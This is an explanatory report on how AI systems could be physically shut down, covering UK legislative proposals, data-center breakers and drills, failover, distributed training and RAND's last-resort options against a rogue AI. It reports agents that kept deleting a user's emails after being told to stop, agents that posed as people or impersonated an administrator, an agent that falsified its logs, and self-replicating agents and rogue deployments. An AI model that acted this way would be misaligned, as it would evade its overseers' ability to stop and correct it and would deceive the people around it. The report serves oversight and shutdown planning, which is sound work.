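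Sobel cited the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 as a precedent. The act already lets ministers make sweeping temporary regulations in a severe emergency, although they didn't use it even during the Covid-19 pandemic. They could perhaps use it to order a data center to shut down, but the operator would have no equipment, contact list or practice for carrying out that lawful order. NC12's main contribution would therefore have been the preparation.

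The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the bill already had a suitable power. It would let the Secretary of State direct a regulated company if an actual or threatened compromise of its systems endangered national security. Narayan said such a direction could require a company to isolate an AI model and stop using it.

One advantage of this power over NC12 is that a threat is enough to trigger it. But it seems to suit the victim of an attack better than the building the attack comes from. A hospital could receive a direction to cut off a compromised AI tool, while a landlord whose tenant was attacking that hospital might answer that its own systems were working perfectly. Narayan's reply also didn't mention shutdown equipment or drills.

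Sobel did not push NC12 to a vote. MPs rejected the three amendments they did vote on, and the bill passed its third reading without a formal vote, as recorded in Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). It reached the House of Lords the next day, and the Lords began committee work on September 1, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

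Three members of the Lords, Tim Clement-Jones, Beeban Kidron and Dido Harding, proposed revising the clause. Their version, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), extends the duties to companies that deploy AI systems on a substantial scale and sets a maximum prison sentence of two years for failing to prepare. It also widens the definition of an emergency to include any AI system operating from a data center.

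That change would cover the agent in the Brown scenario, but the minister could order the shutdown of an individual AI system only if it was deployed on a substantial scale. For a private agent on a few racks, the minister could only order the whole data center shut down, including hospitals' servers. The revised text also misnumbers a cross-reference, so the provision on the operator's right to go to court refers to the subsection on prison sentences instead of the one on officials' powers.

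Clement-Jones separately proposed letting the AI Security Institute, the government's AI testing body, inspect frontier systems and require companies to suspend any that failed its safety standards. This would probably work earlier and more precisely than a data center shutdown, because the institute would deal with the company that controls the model.

ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026) quotes Clement-Jones calling the last-resort powers a "vital safety net". Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud provider Civo, supported the powers but argued that reliance on American technology companies was the larger problem. Boost would gain customers if the government agreed, but many of those customers share his concern. In a survey by the software company Proton, 74% of respondents worried that someone could cut off their access to services.

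By September 11 the UK government had rejected the kill switch. According to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), it reasoned that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available or if others developed it abroad. This is a good argument about models that run in other countries, since a British order could only block access to them. It is weaker for an agent attacking British hospitals from a data center outside London, because cutting the power there would stop those machines, even if the attack later resumed from elsewhere.

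On October 19 the government proposed its own amendment to help it find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Detailed rules and a consultation with industry would follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that the new clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products.

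The bill was still before Parliament in mid-November, with a major vote due on November 24. Eight days before that date, according to *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026), a Lords committee found the bill's security standards too weak.

### Treaty halts and incident shutdowns

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a 2025 paper by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, concerns a halt coordinated by governments. The halt would depend on knowing where AI chips are and keeping them in registered data centers that others can monitor. Concentrating the chips would also make kill switches cheaper, because fewer buildings would need equipment and trained staff.

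The options in Scher and Thiergart's work on verifying AI treaties include unplugging individual servers and disconnecting whole sites. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) proposes a rapid, human-controlled shutdown in an emergency.

These ideas lead to different switches. The last two columns of the table are inferences from how data centers work.

| Kind of stop | Who would order it | What loses power | How to check it | Main difficulty |
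|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC12 | UK minister | A data center or an AI system | Operator's report and the hall's power meter | "Shutdown" has no definition |
| Treaty halt, by server | Governments in the agreement | Selected servers | Inspectors seal the cables and return to look at them | A large site has thousands of servers |
| Treaty halt, by site | Governments in the agreement | Everything in the building | Meters on the grid supply and the generators | Other tenants lose service |
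| Incident shutdown | People managing the incident | Machines running the model | Hall meter, network logs and a search for other copies | Speed |

Checking that a machine is off is much easier than checking what it is doing. Tools that identify training from power use can make mistakes, but an inspector can see that a cable is unplugged. A treaty halt may last for months, so inspectors would have time to count racks and seal them. In an incident, staff would have to rely on power meters first and send someone to check the machines afterward.

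All of these stops still require people on site. If a government ordered a halt at Abilene, its inspectors would need the site's own electricians to show them which breakers to open and to do the work safely.

### AI-only halls and mixed halls

Collateral harm depends largely on decisions the operator makes years before an emergency. In the earlier example, cutting off a 20-rack model spread across 20 breakers took down half the site's computers. If the operator keeps the 20 racks together, two breakers are enough, and at most 18 other racks go down with them. This would make the model less reliable, because one electrical fault could take out the whole model.

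A hall that holds only AI servers would be easier to shut down than a shared one, because staff could cut the power without first checking whether it would affect other tenants, such as a bank or an ambulance service. The hall would need its own breakers and network connections, and it should send its logs to storage elsewhere so that investigators can still read them after the power is cut.

However, separating the machines does not separate their users, so the same AI racks may serve a hospital's chatbot and an agent that is attacking another hospital. NC12's definition covers AI systems that essential services use, so Sobel's clause implies that some of the people it protects will also depend on the system the minister switches off.

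Small colocation sites would find AI-only halls hardest to provide. A landlord with two AI tenants on a floor of fifty customers can't give them their own building, but it could put their racks on marked breakers and record which other tenants share those breakers. OVH did something similar when it divided its sites into zones after the Strasbourg fire. Requiring marked zones would be more realistic than requiring separate halls, and would prevent much of the same damage.

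### Cutting the network before the power

An agent needs a network connection to attack anyone outside the building. Disconnecting the AI zone from the internet would stop new attacks within minutes while leaving the chips running, so investigators could still examine what was in memory. If the alarm turns out to be false, staff can reconnect the cables and restore service without a long restart.

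Staff should leave the management network connected so that they can still power off servers remotely, unless they think the agent has reached that network. They also need a full list of the site's other connections, including private links to other data centers, because missing one could leave the agent online.

After a network cut, the model can still act inside the zone, where it could delete logs or interfere with the management controllers. A sensible order would set a deadline. For example, staff might have ten minutes to isolate the zone and confirm from the carriers' side that no traffic was leaving. If they couldn't confirm it in that time, they would open the breakers.

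They should skip the first step if the agent already controls the network equipment, since the equipment's reports would then be worthless. They should also skip it if the danger is inside the building, such as an agent that has taken over the cooling system.

### Manual and automatic triggers

Some designs would open a breaker automatically when a monitoring system detects a dangerous condition. This would save the 15 minutes that people spend confirming an order and finding the right panel. It would also work if the staff had left, or if someone had persuaded them not to act.

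Automatic kill switches are hard to design because they must trip on a condition that a machine can measure. Breakers already trip on excess current because it is dangerous and easy to detect, but an agent's misbehavior doesn't show up in measurements of a power cable. Even if a breaker were meant only to stop training runs, false alarms alone could make it black out a hall every day if it used the basic test that Kimpson and colleagues simulated.

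Automatic breakers could also cause trouble on the grid. If many sites used the same trigger, a software fault might disconnect them all at once, as voltage dips did in Virginia in 2024. People take longer to open breakers one at a time, but the delay gives the grid dispatcher a chance to respond.

Automation is better suited to the reversible steps. A monitor could automatically pause one job or isolate one zone's network, then call a person to decide whether to cut the power. If that person didn't answer, it would call a second. An automatic power cut might be justified only in a few cases, such as an AI-only test hall where the developer has agreed in advance to accept false alarms.

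### Drills without an outage

NC12 would have required regular emergency exercises but left their form to the regulations. Operators would resist any drill that disconnected paying customers, but a drill that never used the switch wouldn't show whether it worked. Three kinds of exercise could together cover most of what needs testing.

| Drill | What staff do | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
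| Call drill | Confirm a practice order, find the breakers on the printed list and walk to them | Whether the breakers open |
| One-sided test | Open a breaker on one power supply while the second carries the load | Whether the racks lose power when both supplies are off |
| Empty-hall test | Move all work elsewhere, cut the power for real, then restart | How users cope with a sudden loss |

Call drills are easy enough to run every month, and some should happen without warning at three in the morning, when the site has its smallest team. Organizers should measure the time from the first call until the last person reaches the right panel. They also need to make it unmistakable that the order is for practice, to avoid an error like Hawaii's false missile alert.

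The one-sided test is possible at sites with two complete sets of power equipment. A site with 80 breakers that tested two a week would test them all in 40 weeks. During each test the second supply has to carry the whole load alone, so a hidden fault in it would cause the outage the test was designed to avoid. Finding that fault during a test scheduled for a quiet time is still better than finding it during a power failure.

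The best time for an empty-hall test is before a new hall opens, when builders are already testing the electrical system and there are no customers to disturb. Later tests can coincide with major maintenance. Large companies already run similar tests, such as Facebook's "storm" exercises, but to prove that the service survives. A kill-switch drill would need to prove that the chosen machines lost power, so the team should compare the list of racks with the meter reading and investigate any remaining power use.

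A drill should also include the restart. This would show which programs turn servers back on automatically and whether the night shift knows not to help restart them.

### Who may switch the machines back on

Under NC12, the regulations would have to require an incident report and measures to prevent a repeat before the data center could resume operations. This is sensible for the AI servers, but if it applied to the whole building, it could keep a hospital's systems there offline for weeks while an AI company investigated its own model.

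Under a better rule, staff would restart the building in stages. Tenants with no connection to the incident would come back online as soon as staff had confirmed which racks were involved. The suspect racks would stay off until someone outside the company that ran the model agreed to restore them. The order should also have an expiry date, as Perez proposes, so that nobody has to sue to end a shutdown that is no longer needed.

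Electricians have a simple way to enforce such a rule. Each person working on a circuit puts a personal padlock on the open breaker, and nobody can close the breaker until every lock is off. After a shutdown order, the site manager and a government official could each lock the breakers for the suspect racks. A technician who thought the racks had merely lost power would see the locks and a tag explaining them. The locks would cost less than any software control, and an AI agent couldn't remove them.

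### Hospitals and the cost of waiting

Sobel supported the case for NC12 with the 2024 ransomware attack on Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals. The attack disrupted more than 11,000 outpatient appointments and cost at least £32.7 million, according to the debate in Hansard. One of the hospital trusts later found that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to a patient's death. The attack shows how a hostile agent could harm a health service. A shutdown ordered by a minister in error could cause many of the same problems if it cut off a hospital's computers.

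A shutdown would normally be less harmful than ransomware, since the data would survive and service could return within days. Suppose that cutting power to a whole mixed site would cost dependent users £10 million. Staff could instead spend three hours finding the right racks and then disconnect only those, at a cost of £1 million. The comparison is:

extra cost of cutting everything now: £10 million − £1 million = £9 million

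break-even cost of waiting: £9 million ÷ 3 hours = £3 million an hour

If officials are certain that an agent is attacking, they should cut everything when they expect the attack to do more than £3 million of damage an hour. The threshold rises to £6 million if they think there is a 50% chance that the attack is real, and to £30 million if they think the chance is 10%.

Preparation changes the answer more than any of these guesses. If good records and practice cut the search from three hours to 15 minutes, the break-even figure when an attack is certain would rise from £3 million to £36 million an hour. Cutting off the whole site would then rarely make sense. Isolating the AI zone's network during the search would raise the figure further by limiting the damage the agent could do.

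Some of these harms are hard to measure in money. Compensation from the High Court would come too late for a patient on an operating table, and an agent about to disable a city's water supply may do damage that a later shutdown can't reverse. NC12 contains no explicit duty to weigh the harm to other users or to choose the narrowest measure that would work, although Ward told MPs that it included proportionality. A minister acting in a hurry could therefore have ordered a site to close without asking who depended on it.

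The operator could list in advance the essential services on each breaker, with a phone number for each. Ten minutes' warning would let a hospital print its medication charts and delay the next operation, and staff could give that warning while they isolated the network. NC12 would have required a secure line from the data center to the minister but none to the hospital.

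## Does stopping the machines stop the model?

Anyone who says that people can always pull the plug on an AI model is relying on six premises:

1. *Someone notices in time.* Facility staff almost never can, and developers sometimes miss the signs.
2. *Someone locates the hardware.* The records that would show it often belong to several companies.
3. *Someone reaches a person with authority.* Few laws say who that person is.
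4. *The switch works.* Breakers usually do, but backup power or automatic restarts can keep the servers running.
5. *No other copy carries on.*
6. *The harm ends with the computation.*

Better records, laws and drills could make the first four more reliable, but the last two can be false even when everyone at a data center does everything right.

*Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay written after officials at the UK Foreign Office asked that question, lists six properties that make a system hard to switch off. The system can become powerful too fast for people to react, conceal its danger, have no single point of failure, become something people depend on, defend itself, or replicate. Any one of these may be enough. Software engineers deliberately remove single points of failure, and even plan for someone pulling out the power supply. A model can therefore be hard to unplug because its developer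 wanted a reliable service, even if the model does nothing to resist being shut down.

### Copies that carry on

A power cut at one site may not even inconvenience a model's users. Suppose that a developer serves a model from four equal sites, each running at 60% of its capacity. If one site loses power, failover sends its work to the other three:

4 × 60% ÷ 3 = 80% of capacity at each remaining site

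If a second site goes down, demand would be 120% of what the remaining two can handle, so some requests would wait or fail, but the model would still be running.

An agent can also keep working after the machines running its model stop. The program that operates the agent usually keeps a record of its instructions, messages and results on separate servers. The program can send that record to a copy of the model at another site, which then continues the task. To prevent this, the developer's engineers would have to block the model or the agent's account everywhere before anyone cut the power.

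A developer can't stop a model alone if other companies hold the weights. Amazon, for instance, runs copies of other developers' models in accounts that those developers can't enter. Open-weight models are even harder to stop because anyone can download the weights. The developer can withdraw the official download but can't recall existing copies, and nobody has a complete list of them. Stolen weights cause the same problem on a smaller scale.

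Training is also spreading across multiple sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed training, in which one company coordinates a run across several distant data centers, from decentralised training, with which it is often confused. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in a distributed way, and so did Google with Gemini 1.5, although the distances between their sites are not public. The usual method is to train several copies of the model on different data and regularly combine what they have learned. Newer techniques reduce the communication this requires by a factor of up to 500. If each site has a full copy, cutting the power at one leaves complete copies at the others.

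In decentralized training, many people contribute computers and no company is in charge. By mid-2025, startups had trained models with about 10 billion parameters using GPUs on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. In one of these runs, the machines synchronized only once every 38 minutes. The models did worse on tests than others of similar size, but the startups were mainly trying to show that the method worked.

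Some of these projects aim to build a peer-to-peer network, in which the computers coordinate among themselves. If one failed, the others would reorganize and continue, so a technician who unplugged one computer would achieve almost nothing. No training network was fully decentralized in mid-2025. Kryś and colleagues report that people in the field recognized the lack of an off switch but had no clear solution.

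A model might also spread without human help. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that AI agents have copied themselves to other machines in tests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that the skills involved were improving, but only in controlled, simplified settings.

### Four cases

How much one technician can do depends on where the model is running and how many companies run it.

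| Case | Companies that must act | Does one technician's action matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Training run at one campus | One or two: the developer and perhaps the site's operator | Yes, because losing a few racks can stall the whole run |
| Internal model at one developer | One, if the developer cooperates and owns the machines | Usually only a little, because the developer may run it in several places |
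| Public model on three clouds | At least four: the developer and each cloud provider | Hardly at all, because the work moves to other sites |
| Copy on stolen or rented machines | One for each site, once someone has found it | Yes, if the technician disconnects the only copy |

In a training run at one campus, the chips depend on one another's results, so a technician who disconnected a few racks could stall the run until engineers brought in spare machines and restarted from the last checkpoint. The checkpoint would survive, though, and the unfinished model could run on far less hardware than the training needed. Stopping the run for good would require the developer to control every copy of the checkpoint.

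When a model runs only inside the company that developed it, the best person to stop it is an engineer who can end its jobs at every site. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), agents at these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but couldn't have kept it running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

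That reassuring finding may already be out of date, because the report covers March to June 2026 and METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. A company also has to know that the effort is needed. OpenAI thought it had shut down the models involved in the Hugging Face breach, then found another version running six days later.

*Public model on three clouds.* The developer can cut off the service it runs itself, but each cloud provider may have to stop the copies that it sells. Smaller providers and customers with private deployments could add many more companies to the list. Suppose that each company has a 95% chance of stopping all its copies within an hour, independently of the others. The chance that every copy stops is:

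one company: 95%

four companies: 0.95⁴ ≈ 81%

twenty companies: 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

If all twenty companies run equal shares of the model, they will stop about 95% of it on average. They will usually stop most of it but often fail to stop all of it.

If a model were copied onto stolen or rented machines, a single rack with 72 GPUs could hold seven copies, assuming each needs ten GPUs. If those were the only copies running, a technician could end the computation by disconnecting the rack, or the provider could suspend the account remotely. Someone would first have to trace the model to the rack, and whoever held the weights could rent machines from another provider the next day.

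A technician therefore has the most influence over a large training run or a small hidden copy, and is least able to stop a public model, which is what most people have in mind when they talk about shutting down an AI.

### Effects that outlast the model

Cutting the power stops a model from choosing its next action, but it doesn't reverse the actions an agent has already taken, and some of these continue on other people's computers.

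| Action | What remains after the model stops | Who can deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Money in another account, or a transfer that a bank will make later | The bank, if it acts in time; often nobody for cryptocurrency |
| Intrusion | Stolen passwords and hidden ways back into a network | Each victim |
| Message | Readers who believe it or act on it | The real sender can issue a correction |
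| Running script | A program on another company's server | The server's owner |
| Deletion | Missing files | Anyone with a backup |

Even a well-placed user may stop an agent too late to prevent damage. Fortune (2026) describes how Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, watched an agent delete her emails in bulk. The agent kept going when she told it to stop, so she had to shut it down herself. The shutdown could save only the emails the agent hadn't yet deleted.

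Agents can also leave false identities behind. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to collaborate on their tasks. They created an account whose name matched the administrator's except for a Cyrillic letter in place of a nearly identical Latin one. In a separate incident during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents invented human identities and used them to manipulate people. Switching off the servers would stop new messages from such accounts, but the accounts would remain and people could go on trusting them.

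The cleanup can take far more work than the shutdown. The hacking agent in the Brown University scenario has broken into a few hundred organizations. Suppose that there are 300, and that removing every stolen password and hidden entry point takes three people a week at each:

300 organizations × 3 person-weeks = 900 person-weeks, or about 17 years of work for one person

A technician could disconnect the agent's rack in about a minute, but until the victims closed the entry points it had used, another criminal or a restarted copy of the agent might be able to use them. The Conficker worm left a similar problem. A coalition of companies largely prevented its creators from controlling infected computers, but millions remained infected long afterward.

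An agent's logs are often the best guide to what it has left behind. The agent in the Brown scenario falsified its logs, so investigators would have to rely on records from network carriers, banks and victims.

Stopping the model is still worthwhile even if a script it left behind keeps running, because an ordinary script follows fixed instructions and can't study the defenders and change its approach as an agent can. If the script can call another AI model, responders have to block that access too.

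*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes containment, which stops a system from operating freely, from neutralization, which removes the threat so that people can safely lift the restrictions. A hostile system might survive containment in dormant form and return when the networks or data centers reopen. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting computers in a restricted "safe mode" and keeping them there until checks are complete. Leaving the restrictions in place indefinitely would be the surest protection, but society would have to live without the disconnected systems or replace them.

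### RAND's last-resort options

Some proposals address a much worse case, in which an AI system has spread around the world and threatens human survival. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three responses that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice.

*Electromagnetic pulse.* The government would explode nuclear weapons in space so that the resulting pulses damaged electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers. Earth has about 150 million square kilometers of land, so covering a tenth of it would take:

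15 million ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions

Nobody can be sure how much equipment an electromagnetic pulse would disable. A building with metal walls and no windows would weaken the pulse about tenfold, and large data centers may have similar protection. The pulses could cripple the power grid and other systems that people would need to survive and to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the nuclear explosions for the start of a war. Vermeer concludes that the conditions for success are extremely unlikely to hold, especially if the effect has to be global.

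To shut down the internet, officials could try to disrupt the systems that direct traffic, or physically disconnect the exchange points where networks meet. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and the main groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain.

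Interfering with the system that translates website names into numerical addresses looks somewhat easier, because American organizations run nine of its twelve groups of central servers. But saved records would keep much of the system working for about a day, and a capable AI might not need the names. A shutdown would badly disrupt finance, public safety and other essential services. It also wouldn't delete the AI from any computer, so responders would have to delete it while their own communications were down.

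One way to use AI against a rogue AI would be to spread programs that use up the computing power it needs. Another would be to send a specialized AI to find and remove it. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options, although they are still highly speculative. The defending AI could use entire data centers while the rogue AI had only scattered machines. However, the restrictions that kept the defending AI under human control might also make it too weak to win, and without them it could become a second danger. Gruetzemacher considers these tools better suited to removing an AI that other measures have already contained.

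Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools probably wouldn't defeat an AI that had spread worldwide, that governments need to plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that preventing one is especially important because there may be no good response. The study is an early look at a few extreme options, so it doesn't show that every possible response would fail. Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centers, but considers them a better choice than a nuclear pulse when officials know where the targets are.

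That makes it important to act while the model is still in a few known buildings. Gruetzemacher expects most incidents to involve either one data center or a very large number, because a system that has spread beyond the first site will probably have spread widely. If that is right, a site's staff may get only one chance to make a large difference.

### Scarce hardware and partial stops

People who are more optimistic about shutdown can reply that a model needs chips as well as weights. Kryś and colleagues point out that releasing a powerful model's weights doesn't let everyone run it at scale, because that takes specialized hardware, which is usually in large clusters and too expensive for most people. The authorities can go to the companies that own those clusters. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* also accepts that a rogue copy of one of the most capable models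 might need specialized infrastructure and much more hardware than smaller models do.

This reply is much stronger for a thousand copies than for one. At the earlier figures of ten chips per copy and $3 per chip-hour, the rent is:

one copy: 10 chips × $3 = $30 an hour

1,000 copies: 10,000 chips × $3 = $30,000 an hour, or $720,000 a day

A thief with a stolen credit card might rent enough hardware to run one copy of the model, which could work on many requests at once. A thousand copies would fill about 139 racks and draw 18 megawatts before cooling. A cloud provider would notice a new customer that large and would probably want to know who was paying. An agent that spread its copies among many providers would be harder to spot, but it would need more accounts, payments and false identities, any of which could expose it.

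A partial stop can therefore buy time. Suppose that responders disconnect 95% of a model's copies and that the remaining 5% can double every week. The model would need about 4.3 weeks to return to its original size:

log₂(100 ÷ 5) ≈ 4.3 doublings

If the copies could double every day, it would need less than five days. Providers could slow this growth by refusing to rent chips to unverified customers, and could stop the growth if the surviving copies found no other hardware. The delay would also help the victims close the entry points the agent had been using. The delay would be much less useful if a single copy could do irreversible harm.

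Today's large models also depend on data center technicians to replace failed parts, whereas Vermeer's extreme scenario assumes an AI that can survive without human maintenance. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, nearly eight a day, most of them caused by hardware faults. If technicians stopped making repairs, a model would gradually lose the machines it ran on. This would be far too slow to stop an attack in progress, but it would make it hard for an AI to keep a large data center running against the wishes of its staff.

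*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that each step from an initial failure to a global catastrophe needs its own evidence, and that blocking one essential step can reduce the risk from that route. An experiment in which a model copies itself is evidence for one step, but it doesn't show that the copies could avoid every provider looking for them and still find and pay for enough chips.
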